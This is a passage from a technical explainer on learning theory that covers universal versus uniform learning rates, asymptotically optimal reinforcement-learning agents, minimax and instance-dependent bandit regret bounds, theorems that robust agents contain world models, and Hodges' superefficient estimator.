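A class can allow an exponential rate even when PAC learning is impossible. For example, suppose there are infinitely many buildings, the kth with k rooms. Some unknown set of rooms in one building is occupied, and every other room is empty. The learner sees randomly drawn rooms. For any fixed distribution, either occupied rooms almost never come up, and "all empty" is right, or one turns up soon and leaves only finitely many possibilities. The rate is exponential in both cases. But for any number of examples n, the rooms could all come from a building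 with far more than n rooms. The learner has then seen almost none of the rooms it must classify, and if coin tosses decided which ones are occupied, it gets nearly half of them wrong.

The choice of algorithm matters more here than in PAC learning, where any algorithm that picks a classifier fitting the data gets close to the best worst-case rate. Bousquet and colleagues give examples of classes that can be learned at exponential rates, but on which some of these algorithms learn arbitrarily slowly. *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization* (2024) finds four possible rates for these algorithms, including log(n)/n.

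Later work extends the theory to noisy labels, where even the best classifier in the class makes mistakes and error is measured as the excess over that classifier's. According to *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (2026), finite classes keep the exponential rate, while infinite classes get a nearly exponential rate, a rate slightly faster than 1/√n or arbitrarily slow rates, depending on the same two games. Picking the classifier that best fits the data does worse on some of these classes. *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (2025) shows that this method achieves e^−n for finite classes and a rate faster than 1/√n for infinite classes that are PAC learnable, but never the nearly exponential rate. *Universal Multiclass Transductive Online Learning* (2026) establishes another three-way division for learners that predict labels one after another from infinitely many possible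 labels, with a separate limit on mistakes for each sequence.

*Marginal-Nonuniform Multiclass Learning* (2026) studies guarantees between the uniform and universal kinds, and again finds exponential, linear and arbitrarily slow rates. *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation* (2026) examines whether one learner can have both a good universal rate and a good uniform rate in regression with squared loss.

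### Can a user rely on a rate with unknown constants?

The case for universal rates is that they describe what people measure. An engineer who trains a classifier on larger and larger samples from one source measures the learning curve for that source. Bousquet and colleagues point out that measuring a PAC rate would require repeating the experiment on many sources and keeping only the worst result at each sample size.

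The argument against this is that nobody can calculate a sample size from a rate with unknown constants. In the example of the single unknown label, suppose a user wants an expected error of at most 0.0001. If the user knows that p is 0.1, 59 examples are enough. A user who doesn't know p can use the worst-case bound, which shows that about 1,840 examples are enough for every p. The example of the occupied rooms has no such bound.

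A universal rate also does not exclude delayed learners. A classifier that ignores its first billion examples and then learns exponentially fast still has an exponential rate, because the constant C can be large enough to account for the delay.

A user of a classifier can at least notice this delay by testing it on fresh labelled examples, but this defence of per-environment guarantees is weaker for agents. Arm 1 pays equally often in A and B, so nothing in the delayed learner's first billion rounds shows that it is losing 0.2 coins per round in B.

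### Agents in any computable environment

In general environments, an early action can change everything that follows, so theorists often compare the agent with the best it can still do. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) define two such criteria in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*. Let V*(t) be the highest expected discounted future reward that any policy could achieve from the agent's position at time t, and let V(t) be the corresponding value for the agent's own policy, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class, V*(t) − V(t) tends to zero, and weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this difference over time tends to zero. In environments that involve chance, the convergence must occur with probability 1.

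"Always arm 1" meets neither criterion on the pair, because its shortfall in B is always 0.2. Cohen, Catt and Hutter explain in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) that in a two-armed bandit, strong optimality requires the probability of playing the better arm to tend to 1. Weak optimality requires only that the share of plays on that arm tend to 1, so the agent may still explore the worse arm for whole stretches if these become rare enough. Both criteria measure from the agent's current position, so an agent stuck in a trap still counts as optimal.

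Lattimore and Hutter proved that, for every computable discount, no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. The proof depends on the policy being deterministic. With γ = 0.99, it runs as follows.

1. In a plain environment, the action "up" always pays 0.5 and "down" pays nothing. A strongly optimal policy must eventually give up long runs of "down", since each one lowers its value by a fixed amount. So there is a round T after which it never plays "down" 29 times in a row.
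2. Build another environment that is the same until T. From then on, 29 consecutive plays of "down" unlock a prize, and the 29th and every later play of "down" pays 1.
3. The policy never unlocks the prize, so it sees the same rewards as in the plain environment and makes the same choices. Its value is at most 0.5.
4. A policy that plays "down" from now on gives up 28 rounds of reward and then receives 1 for ever. This is worth 0.99²⁸, or about 0.75. The shortfall therefore stays at about 0.25 or more.

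A randomised policy has no fixed round T after which it stops exploring, so nobody can design an environment that exploits that round. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, point out that such a policy can let its probability of exploring fall to zero and still explore infinitely often, for example by exploring with probability 1/t in round t. They use this to construct Inq, an agent that is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including those that involve chance. The agent's horizon must be bounded, meaning that it does not become ever more farsighted. Geometric discounting satisfies this condition.

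Inq assigns a probability to every computable environment. It considers expeditions, which are plans for learning as much as possible in a given number of rounds, of every length, and it is more likely to follow an expedition the more it expects to learn from it. It decides again in each round whether to continue, because committing to long expeditions would make its value drop sharply again and again. Its prior has finite entropy, so there is only a finite amount to learn, and the expected gain from every expedition tends to zero. Inq therefore comes to predict correctly where each expedition would lead, and it then explores less and less and chooses well.

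Inq plans with explicit models of its environment. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) shows that an agent can get arbitrarily close to strong optimality without such models, by predicting its own future rewards from its history. Their agent, AIQI, always takes random actions at a fixed rate, so it comes within a chosen ε of the best value instead of converging to it. The theorem also assumes that the agent's candidate predictors include the correct one. This is a demanding condition because the rewards depend on the agent's actions, which in turn depend on its predictions.

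Weak optimality is easier to achieve but still requires a lot of exploration. No computable deterministic policy achieves it, because an environment can simulate the policy and give a reward of 1 only when the agent does something else. For the policy "always arm 1", this is the environment where arm 1 never gives a reward and arm 2 always does. For geometric discounting and deterministic environments, Lattimore and Hutter give an incomputable policy that is weakly optimal. It acts as if the true environment were the first one in a list that fits its history, and in round t, with probability 1/t, it starts a burst of about log t random actions. The bursts have to lengthen so that they eventually cover the whole effective horizon, because shorter ones could never unlock a reward like the one in the proof.

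On average, fewer than 100 of the first 10,000 rounds go to these bursts, so the policy loses little reward to them. But to unlock the prize with γ = 0.99, a burst must contain 29 plays of "down" in a row, and the chance that any given 29 random choices are all "down" is about 1 in 540 million. If the list puts the plain environment first, the policy needs more than 10^8,000 rounds to have an even chance of finding the prize, yet it is still weakly asymptotically optimal.

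BayesExp, another of Lattimore and Hutter's agents, explores whenever it expects to learn more than a slowly falling threshold. It then follows the most informative policy it can find for an entire effective horizon. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* reports that BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal in stochastic environments as well as deterministic ones, provided that its horizon grows more slowly than its age. If the horizon grew in proportion to the agent's age, each period of exploration would take up a substantial share of its life, and no deterministic policy could be weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Leike gives no convergence rates for any of these agents. A PAC bound would normally require the waiting time to be polynomial in 1/ε and 1/δ, which is impossible in environments this general.

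## What does a worst-case bound over a class rule out?

Consistency allows a policy to play arm 1 for a billion rounds before it tests arm 2. A worst-case bound can exclude such a policy, along with "always arm 1", because it limits the regret at a stated number of rounds in every environment of the class. The lowest limit that any policy can meet is the minimax regret of the class:

R*ₙ(E) = min over π of the max over ν ∈ E of Rₙ(π, ν)

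(In an infinite class the minimum and maximum may not exist, so mathematicians use the infimum and supremum instead.) The 101-round trial of arm 2 keeps the regret below 21 in both A and B, so the minimax regret of the pair over 10,000 rounds is also below 21. That is about a hundredth of the 2,000 coins that either constant policy can lose.

A policy that ignores its observations has regret of at least 1,000 in A or B, even if it randomises. If it plays arm 2 in an expected share s of the rounds, that share is the same in both environments, so its regret is 2,000s in A and 2,000(1 − s) in B. These sum to 2,000, so the larger is at least 1,000. Any uniform bound below 1,000 on this pair therefore excludes every such policy. A uniform bound of 2,000 excludes no policy, since that is the maximum possible regret.

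### How small can the worst case be?

The class of all two-armed bandits is harder than the pair, because the gap between the arms may be too small to detect. Two environments are enough to prove that every policy has substantial regret somewhere in a class, provided that behavior that is good in one is bad in the other and the data hardly distinguish them. Liu calls these properties competition and similarity in *Lecture 8* of a reinforcement learning course. The two requirements conflict, because a larger gap increases the regret from each mistake but also makes mistakes easier to avoid.

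Liu's proof uses K arms whose rewards follow normal distributions with variance 1.

1. Fix any policy. In the first environment, arm 1 has mean Δ and all other arms have mean 0. There are n rounds and K − 1 other arms, so at least one of these, arm j, gets no more than n/(K − 1) plays on average.
2. The second environment is the same except that arm j has mean 2Δ, which makes it the best arm.
3. Only plays of arm j provide evidence about which environment this is. The relative entropy between two distributions is the average amount by which one observation from the first raises the logarithm of the odds in its favour. For normal distributions with means 0 and 2Δ it is 2Δ², so the expected evidence D from the whole run is at most 2nΔ²/(K − 1).
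4. Consider the event that the policy plays arm 1 in at most half of the rounds. By the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, the probability of this event in the first environment plus the probability of its opposite in the second is at least ½e^(−D).
5. The event costs at least nΔ/2 in the first environment, and its opposite costs at least nΔ/2 in the second. The two regrets therefore add up to at least (nΔ/4)e^(−D).
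6. Set Δ = ½√((K − 1)/n), which makes D at most ½. The sum is then at least √(n(K − 1))/(8√e), so the regret in one of the environments is at least √(n(K − 1))/(16√e).

With two arms and 10,000 rounds, the gap is 0.005 and the bound is about 3.8. For rewards between 0 and 1, *Explore First, Exploit Next* (Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz, 2018) gives the bound (1/20)·min{√(Kn), n}, or about 7 coins. These constants are loose, but the √n growth rate is tight, so quadrupling the number of rounds doubles the worst-case regret.

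The worst gap for the policy is about 1/√n, which is 0.01 when n is 10,000 rounds. With a gap of 0.001, playing the wrong arm every round loses only 10 coins. With a gap of 0.2, about a hundred plays identify the better arm. With a gap of 0.01, playing the wrong arm every round loses 100 coins, and finding the better arm takes on the order of 10,000 plays, the entire run.

Some policies come within a constant factor of the lower bound. They build on UCB ("upper confidence bound"), which always plays the arm with the highest optimistic estimate, meaning the arm's average reward so far plus a margin that shrinks as the arm gets more plays. UCB's worst-case regret is of order √(nK log n). According to *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits* (Lattimore, 2015), two refinements of UCB, called MOSS and OC-UCB, remove the logarithm and achieve order √(nK). In MOSS, the margin falls to zero once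 an arm has had about n/K plays, its equal share of the run. The minimax regret of K-armed bandits is therefore of order √(nK).

### The price of favouring one arm

A designer may have reason to expect arm 1 to be best. Lattimore gives the example of a company that tries out new strategies and wants especially small regret if its existing strategy is nearly optimal. How much regret must the company then accept if its existing strategy is not nearly optimal?

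Let Rᵢ be the largest amount by which a policy can fall short of "always arm i" in any bandit whose mean rewards differ by at most 1. The designer would like Rᵢ to be at most Bᵢ for each arm, where each Bᵢ lies between 0 and n. Lattimore proves that, up to constant factors, this is possible exactly when

Bᵢ ≥ min{n, Σ n/Bⱼ} for every arm i, with the sum over all j ≠ i

If the reward noise is standard normal, the numbers 8(Rᵢ + K) satisfy the theorem's condition for every policy. Conversely, for any numbers Bᵢ that satisfy the condition, a version of MOSS with a different margin for each arm achieves Rᵢ ≤ 252Bᵢ for every arm. The set of the best achievable combinations of the Rᵢ is called the Pareto regret frontier.

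With two arms, the condition reduces to B₁ × B₂ ≥ n. A rough calculation shows why. Detecting that one arm is better by Δ takes about 1/Δ² plays of the arm in doubt. If arm 1 is better by Δ, playing arm 2 that often loses about 1/Δ coins. A policy that tests arm 2 less often will miss the gap when arm 2 is better by Δ, and then loses about nΔ coins. The product of these two losses is about n. For 10,000 rounds, the condition allows the following combinations.

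| Smallest gap the policy can detect | Bound for arm 1 | Bound for arm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1 | 10,000 |

The table shows only how the bounds trade off against each other. The factor of 252 would turn a bound of 100 into 25,200, which is more than a policy can lose in 10,000 rounds. In longer runs, the theorem gives useful bounds despite its constants. Over 100 million rounds, a policy that treats two arms equally has a worst case of at least 1,248 coins on each. If a policy's worst case for arm 1 is 98 coins, its worst case for arm 2 is at least 15,623.

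"Always arm 1" is at the bottom of the table, with no regret relative to arm 1 and up to 10,000 relative to arm 2. Like the dominance test, the frontier doesn't reject constant policies, but it does show how steeply lowering the bound for one arm raises the bound for another. With more arms, reducing B₁ forces the bound for some other arm up to at least (K − 1)n/B₁. Lattimore calls the results "elegant, but disappointing". With 11 arms and a million rounds, equal treatment allows a bound of about 3,200 for every arm, but cutting the bound for arm 1 to 100 raises another arm's to at least 100,000.

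Favouring one arm adds far less regret relative to the others when the agent sees the rewards of all the arms in every round, including those it did not play. Theorists call this the experts setting, because a forecaster who follows one expert can still check what the others predicted. Hutter and Poland showed in 2005 that a learner can give each expert i a prior weight ρᵢ and have worst-case regret of order √(−n ln ρᵢ) relative to that expert. With two experts, 10,000 rounds and weights of 0.9999 and 0.0001, the formula gives about 1 for the favourite and about 300 for the other, where a bandit policy that favoured one arm as strongly would face 10,000. The bandit policy does worse because it tests the other arm less, and so loses evidence that the favourite is a mistake, which a learner in the experts setting would see whichever expert it followed.

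### What a uniform bound implies about behaviour

Suppose a policy has regret of at most 21 in both A and B. Each play of the wrong arm adds 0.2 coins to the regret, so on average the policy plays arm 2 in at most 105 of the 10,000 rounds in A and at least 9,895 in B. The policy is the same in both environments and only its observations differ, so its actions must depend on what it observes.

An inequality from Garivier and colleagues measures how much evidence this takes. Let Z be any quantity between 0 and 1 that depends only on the history, such as the share of rounds in which the policy plays arm 2. Then

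Σ E_ν[Nₐ]·KL(νₐ, ν′ₐ) ≥ kl(E_ν[Z], E_ν′[Z]), with the sum over all arms a

Here Nₐ is the number of plays of arm a, KL is the relative entropy between that arm's rewards in the two environments, and kl is the relative entropy between two coins with the given probabilities of heads. The inequality limits how much a policy's behaviour can differ between the environments, given how much evidence its plays provide to tell them apart. For the pair, arm 1 contributes nothing to the left-hand side and each play of arm 2 contributes 0.4 × ln(7/3), or about 0.34. The right-hand side is at least 4.45 if the average share of arm 2 rises from at most 1.05 per cent in A to at least 98.95 per cent in B. Such a policy must therefore play arm 2 at least 13 times in A on average, which adds at least 2.6 coins of regret. So the minimax regret of the pair lies between 2.6 and 21.

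For A and B, the agent needs to distinguish only two possibilities. If a regret bound covers many more situations, the agent's choices have to reflect much more about the world to meet it.

### Causal models from robust decisions

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, start with one environment, described by variables that influence each other, and consider all the environments that result from certain changes to it. A local intervention changes the value of a variable by a fixed rule, such as setting it to a constant or shifting it by 2. A mixture applies one of several interventions at random with stated probabilities. The agent is told which mixture applies and must have regret of at most δ under every mixture of local interventions.

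An agent's decisions can reveal the original environment. Suppose an agent chooses whether to take an umbrella, and gets 1 point for taking it in the rain or leaving it at home on a dry day, and 0 otherwise. It normally rains with probability p. Now suppose someone makes it rain with probability q and leaves the weather alone otherwise, so that the chance of rain is q + (1 − q)p. An optimal agent starts taking the umbrella when this reaches one half. If an observer gradually raises q and sees the agent switch at q = 0.375, they can solve for p and get 0.2. An agent with regret of up to 0.02 may switch at any q between about 0.363 and 0.388, which puts the observer's estimate of p off by at most 0.016. The policy "always take the umbrella" never switches, so it reveals nothing about p, but it has a regret of 1 when an intervention makes every day dry.

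Interventions also reveal what causes what. If the agent can see a barometer, it should rely on the reading on normal days and ignore it when someone has set the needle by hand. A policy that does this reflects the fact that barometers don't cause rain.

The theorem has several conditions:

- The agent's decision does not influence the variables that determine its reward, so it covers prediction and diagnosis but not robots that move things.
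- The best policy is not the same for every possible distribution of the variables. This excludes tasks that a single fixed policy would always solve.
- The variables have finitely many values and include all common causes.
- The result holds for almost all environments, because in finely tuned ones a variable may have no effect on the expected reward.

Under these conditions, an optimal agent's policies determine the whole causal graph and all the probabilities among the variables that affect the reward. If the agent's regret is at most δ, the recovered graph may lack some weak causal links, and the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to δ when δ is small. Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret under such changes.

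*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) has since removed the restriction on what the agent's decision may influence. Another criticism, made in the Alignment Forum post *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*, is that real agents must detect changes with their own senses, while the theorem's agent is given a description of them. Richens and Everitt reasonably answer that an agent that adapts without the description could also adapt when given it, by ignoring it, so the theorem covers that agent too.

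### World models from many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, vary the agent's goals and keep the environment's dynamics fixed. The environment has finitely many states, the agent sees the current state, and the probabilities of moving between states don't change over time. Every state is reachable from every other, so there are no permanent traps. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach the door, then open it", or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The agent's policy is deterministic and satisfies a bound that is uniform over goals. For every goal of depth up to d, the policy's probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

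The proof offers the agent bets. Suppose a door opens with an unknown probability p at each push. The goal is to push it 100 times and either start with action a and have it open at most k times, or start with action b and have it open more than k times. The first action commits the agent to one side of the bet. A good agent picks the likelier side, so it changes from b to a when k is near 100p, and the observer can read off p from the change. This works for every transition in the environment, and the error is at most

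√(2p(1 − p)/((d − 1)(1 − δ)))

For p = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 at depth d = 101 and at most 0.007 at d = 10,001. An agent whose success rate is far below the best possible must still encode accurate probabilities if it maintains that rate at great depth.

No such result holds for goals whose success depends only on the next state. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal for all such goals, its policy places no limits on any transition probability. They also criticise the good regulator theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970), which people often summarise as "every good regulator must be a model of the system". The theorem's "model" is just a deterministic policy, which could be constant.

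*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to randomised policies if δ is below one half. Above that, an agent could decide every bet by a fair coin toss, achieve at least half of the best success rate and reveal nothing. The extension also covers agents that can't see the full state, but only if their goals refer to the true states. An agent whose goals refer only to its observations may be optimal without any information about the states behind them.

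The most questionable assumption is that the agent succeeds on every goal. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that, for every δ below 1, a suboptimal deterministic policy that depends only on the goal and the current state violates the bound on some sufficiently deep goal. This is consistent with the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which fixes the maximum depth and lets the policy depend on the whole history. It also shows that as the depth grows, the assumption becomes harder to satisfy while the conclusion becomes more informative. Lu and colleagues instead certify individual transitions on which the agent does well. In their experiments at depth 100, this lowers the error bound from about 5.3 to 0.7 per cent. But their test requires the true probability of the transition, or a good estimate of it, so it suits an audit in a simulator better than the study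 of an unknown environment.

Success on average may be enough to recover accurate probabilities from an agent. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and all of them failed completely on some goals at every depth d tested. The probabilities recovered from these agents were still accurate on average, with an error that fell roughly as 1/√d. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a bound on the average error for agents, including randomised ones, whose regret is small on average over a set of bets. With 10,000 attempts per bet and an average shortfall of 2 per cent, the average error is at most about 0.05. Nayebi adds that no theorem of this type can guarantee that an agent distinguishes situations its goals never test.

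### Does containing a model mean having learned it?

All these theorems are about the information in a policy. *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model* calls the term "world model" misleading for this reason. The post takes a world model to be a part of the agent that it uses to reason, whereas the theorem shows only that an outsider can reconstruct a model by querying the policy. Richens and colleagues accept this limit in their later paper, where they say their theorem proves that a model is present in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan.

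The theorems also don't rule out a lucky guess. If someone guessed all the transition probabilities correctly and wrote them into a fixed program, it would succeed at every goal without learning anything. A guarantee excludes such a program only if it covers environments with different transition probabilities and the agent has to find out which one it is in, as with a uniform bound over A and B.

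Still, a lucky guess becomes less likely as a policy has more to get right. *How much information does an optimal policy contain about …*, a LessWrong post that explains a 2026 paper, covers deterministic policies that depend only on the current state. If the reward differs between at least two states, each of these policies is the unique best one in an equal share of all possible environments. With 20 states and 5 actions there are 5²⁰ policies, so each one, constant or not, is best in about one environment in 95 trillion. Knowing which policy is optimal therefore provides about 46 bits of information about the environment. That much is hard to guess, but it is far too little to determine the transition probabilities, which is why Richens and colleagues need so many goals. Policies that are only close to optimal are also much easier to find by chance.

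### Are worst-case bounds too pessimistic?

Critics of minimax regret usually object that it describes the hardest environment in the class, which the user may never meet. The hard bandits in the lower-bound proof have gaps of around 1/√n, and for a fixed gap the regret of a good policy grows only logarithmically. Garivier and colleagues distinguish lower bounds for one "well-chosen" difficult problem from lower bounds that hold for every problem. They prove bounds of the second kind, which show that regret grows almost linearly at first, while there is too little evidence to tell the arms apart, and logarithmically only later.

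Preparing for the worst case can also reduce reward in other environments. MOSS explores only enough to achieve the minimax regret, and when the gaps between arms are unequal, the more cautious UCB can have much lower regret. The effect seems to be small in practice, since MOSS had significant problems in Lattimore's example only with a billion rounds and a thousand arms.

A more serious difficulty is that minimax regret depends on the class. Over a million rounds, a 161-round trial of arm 2 keeps the regret below 33 coins in both A and B, whereas the bound of Garivier and colleagues implies that every policy has a regret of at least 70 coins in some two-armed bandit. If the class is too large, minimax regret excludes no policy. With the infinitely many numbered buttons described earlier, every policy has a worst-case regret of n, so every policy, including "always button 1", achieves the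 minimax regret. Classes with irreversible mistakes often have no useful uniform bound either.

A user can compute a worst-case bound before the agent starts, even if the gap is unknown. The bound is also only mildly pessimistic when the class is reasonable, since regret of order √(nK) means an average loss per round of order √(K/n), which tends to zero as n grows. A designer can still get good performance in easy environments. Lattimore shows that a modified UCB has logarithmic regret for fixed gaps, while its worst-case regret stays within a factor of about √(log n) of the frontier. The objection therefore counts against using the worst case over the whole class as the only standard. Statisticians also use a finer standard, local minimax risk, which takes the worst case only over environments close to the true one.

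## Can a guarantee be better in easy environments without rewarding luck?

A worst-case bound gives every environment the limit that suits the hardest one, which is too loose for an easy environment such as A. A limit specific to A would be more informative, but the lowest regret in A is zero, and only a policy that never tests arm 2 achieves it. A useful standard has to lie between these extremes, depending on the environment but impossible to meet by luck.

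Statisticians have looked for such standards since the early 1950s, when Joseph Hodges showed that an estimator can be consistent and still benefit from a lucky guess.

### Hodges' estimator

Suppose the data are n independent observations from a normal distribution with unknown mean θ and variance 1. The sample mean has a standard error of 1/√n, so n times its expected squared error is 1 for every θ. Hodges' estimator returns the sample mean if that mean is at least n^(−1/4) from zero, and otherwise returns zero.

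With 10,000 observations, the cutoff is 0.1 and the standard error is 0.01. If θ = 0, the sample mean would have to be off by ten standard errors to cross the cutoff, so the estimator is almost certainly exactly right. If θ = 0.05, the sample mean almost always falls below the cutoff and the estimator returns zero. Its squared error is 0.0025, or 25 after multiplying by n. The table gives this scaled error for larger samples, compared with 1 for the sample mean at every sample size.

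| Observations | Cutoff | Scaled error at θ = 0 | At θ = 0.05 | At half the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | about 0 | 25 | 25 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.032 | about 0 | 1 | 250 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.01 | about 0 | 1 | 2,500 |

For any fixed θ other than zero, the scaled error of Hodges' estimator converges to 1 as the sample grows. If we take the limit separately at each θ, the estimator is therefore never worse than the sample mean, and it is better at zero. But at every sample size there is still a region where it does badly. As the sample grows, this region moves towards zero and the scaled error there increases without limit.

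The same construction works for any guess, not just zero. The estimator uses the data only to check that the guess isn't badly wrong.

### Three responses

Vovk distinguishes three responses to superefficient estimators. Statisticians can exclude them from comparison, show that an estimator can be superefficient at only a few values of the parameter θ, or judge an estimator's performance at θ partly by its performance at nearby values.

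Hodges' estimator is consistent, so excluding it requires a stricter rule than consistency. One option is to admit only estimators whose scaled errors converge in distribution uniformly in θ. Wolfowitz objected to arbitrary eligibility rules but accepted this one because he thought it had a practical meaning for statisticians. Pfanzagl applied Wolfowitz's objection to this rule too, asking why a statistician should use only estimators whose scaled errors converge at all.

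The second response began with Lucien Le Cam, who announced in 1952 that the points of superefficiency have Lebesgue measure zero, so a parameter value drawn from any smooth distribution would almost surely miss them. Wolfowitz found that Le Cam's published proof was wrong, and Le Cam and Bahadur later gave correct proofs.

Vovk's theorem is a sharper result of this kind. It shows that a computable estimator can be superefficient only at computable values. The proof turns the estimator into a program for calculating any value θ at which it is superefficient. The program starts with a short interval around θ. The values in this interval at which the estimator is about as accurate as at θ must lie close together, because otherwise the estimator could distinguish values that cannot be told apart from the data. The program can therefore find a shorter interval that contains all these values,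 including θ, and repeat the process to calculate θ to any accuracy. A related argument shows that any estimator, computable or not, is superefficient at most at countably many values.

These results don't help when the class has only two environments, as with A and B. They can also fail when the unknown is a curve instead of a number. *Superefficiency in Nonparametric Function Estimation* (Brown, Low and Zhao, 1997) compares an estimator's error on each curve with the minimax error over all curves that are no rougher. It constructs an estimator for which the ratio of the two errors tends to zero for every curve except the zero curve, so the estimator is superefficient at almost every curve.

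The estimator's worst-case error also stays within a factor of 2.5 of the minimax error in the limit, so this result is not luck. The worst case changes with the sample size, as it does with the learning curves for classifiers, so any fixed curve eventually becomes easier than the hardest one. Brown and colleagues conclude that limits taken at a fixed curve are unreliable for choosing between estimators.

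### The worst case near the truth

The third response led to the local asymptotic minimax theorem of Jaroslav Hájek and Le Cam. Under regularity conditions on the statistical model, it sets a lower limit on every estimator's worst error near a value θ₀:

lim (c → ∞) lim inf (n → ∞) inf over θ̂ of sup over |θ − θ₀| ≤ c/√n of n·E_θ[(θ̂ − θ)²] ≥ 1/I(θ₀)

Here θ̂ is any estimator based on n observations, and I(θ₀) is the Fisher information. The neighbourhood shrinks at the same rate as the standard error, so it contains the values that are hard to distinguish from θ₀.

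For the normal distribution with variance 1, the right-hand side is 1, which the sample mean achieves. With 10,000 observations and c = 5, the neighbourhood of zero extends to 0.05, where Hodges' estimator has a scaled error of 25. For any fixed c, its worst scaled error in the neighbourhood tends to at least c² as the number of observations grows. An estimator that always returns zero has a worst scaled error of exactly c², so Hodges' estimator gains nothing from using the data here.

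The theorem still allows different limits for easy and hard cases. For a coin that lands heads with probability p, the limit is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but about 0.01 at p = 0.01. The observed share of heads achieves both limits without anyone having to guess p in advance.

This standard is most convincing when nearby values are about equally plausible. Vovk notes that it is less convincing when a single value has a substantial probability of its own, such as zero difference between two treatments. A statistician who thinks zero is likely may reasonably accept larger errors at values near it.

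The theorem describes a limit, but there are also results for finite samples. Duchi and Ruan (2020), in *A constrained risk inequality for general losses*, calculate what an estimator must lose at one distribution if it does very well at another. If its expected squared error is at most δ² under P₀, then its expected squared error under P₁ is at least

(Δ − δ√ρ)², whenever the bracket is positive

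Here Δ is the distance between the two true values, and ρ is the average under P₁ of the likelihood ratio of P₁ to P₀. This average is close to 1 when P₀ and P₁ are hard to tell apart from the data. For n observations from normal distributions with means 0 and θ and variance 1, ρ equals exp(nθ²). Suppose an estimator based on 10,000 observations has a scaled error of only 0.001 at zero. At θ = 0.02, two standard errors away, ρ is about 55 and the estimator's scaled error must be at least 3.1, about three times that of the sample mean.

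Another finite-sample approach compares each distribution with its hardest alternative. Asi, Duchi and colleagues (2024), in *Universally Instance-Optimal Mechanisms for Private Statistical Estimation*, define the local minimax risk at P₀ as

sup over P₁ of inf over algorithms of max over P ∈ {P₀, P₁} of the expected error under P

The alternative P₁ is chosen before the algorithm, so the algorithm can be designed with knowledge of both candidates but not of which one produced the data. This knowledge doesn't help a constant guess, which must be wrong by at least half the distance between the two true values in one of the cases. For environment A in the class {A, B}, the only alternative is B, and the equivalent quantity for regret is the minimax regret of the pair, which is between 2.6 and 21 coins.

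Asi and colleagues call an algorithm instance-optimal if its error is within a constant factor of this risk at every P₀. The algorithm isn't given P₀ or the alternative. They construct private algorithms that achieve this up to logarithmic factors for general problems of estimating one number. They also prove that an algorithm that beats their lower bound at one distribution must do worse at another.

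Duchi and Ruan want a lower bound that depends on the distribution, that some estimator achieves for every distribution, and that no estimator can beat for one distribution without doing worse for another. No bound has all three properties when there are three or more unknown means. Charles Stein discovered that shrinking all the estimates towards a fixed point can then reduce the total error whatever the true means are.

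### The Lai and Robbins bound

For bandits, the best-known standard that depends on the environment is the lower bound that Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 for certain families of reward distributions. Burnetas and Katehakis later extended it. Let Nₐ(n) be the number of plays of a worse arm a in n rounds. For every consistent policy,

lim inf (n → ∞) E[Nₐ(n)]/ln n ≥ 1/Kₐ

where Kₐ measures how easily the agent can rule out that arm a is really the best. It is the smallest relative entropy between the arm's actual rewards and any reward distribution in the class with a mean above that of the best arm.

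In environment A, arm 2 pays with probability 0.3 and would be the best arm only if that probability were above 0.5. The relative entropy between coin flips with these two probabilities is about 0.082. For 10,000 rounds, the formula gives ln(10,000)/0.082, or about 112 plays of arm 2, which lose about 22 coins. Garivier and colleagues give a short proof, which for A runs as follows.

1. Change arm 2 so that it pays with a probability slightly above 0.5, and leave arm 1 as it is. Arm 2 is now the better arm.
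2. A consistent policy must play arm 1 fewer than n^α times in the changed environment, for any α > 0, once n is large enough. In A, its share of plays on arm 2 must tend to zero.
3. Only plays of arm 2 help to distinguish the two environments. By the inequality of Garivier and colleagues that relates evidence to behaviour, the plays of arm 2 in A must provide total evidence of at least about (1 − α) ln n.
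4. Each play provides about 0.082, so the policy needs about (1 − α) ln(n)/0.082 plays. Since α can be as small as we like, the bound follows.

The bound depends on the environment. If arm 2 paid with probability 0.1, about 25 plays would be enough, and the agent would lose 10 coins in total. The bound also depends on the class of possible environments. If only A and B are possible, the agent has to rule out only a probability of 0.7, and the formula gives about 27 plays.

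The bound must be restricted to consistent policies, because "always arm 1" never plays arm 2 in A and would violate it. Garivier and colleagues put conditions on policies explicitly to exclude ones like this, which do extremely well in some bandits without being useful.

Hodges' estimator is consistent in the statistical sense and still beats Fisher's bound at a point, whereas no consistent bandit policy beats the Lai and Robbins bound in any environment. This is because the bandit proof compares A with a fixed alternative, and consistency requires small regret in every fixed environment. In estimation, the alternatives that matter move closer to θ as the sample grows, and performance at each fixed θ does not determine performance at these moving alternatives.

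### What the bound leaves open

The Lai and Robbins bound holds in the limit, so 112 is not a minimum for an actual run of 10,000 rounds. The consistent policy that waits a billion rounds before testing arm 2 doesn't play it at all in such a run. If arm 2 paid with probability 0.49, the formula would give about 46,000 plays, more than the number of rounds.

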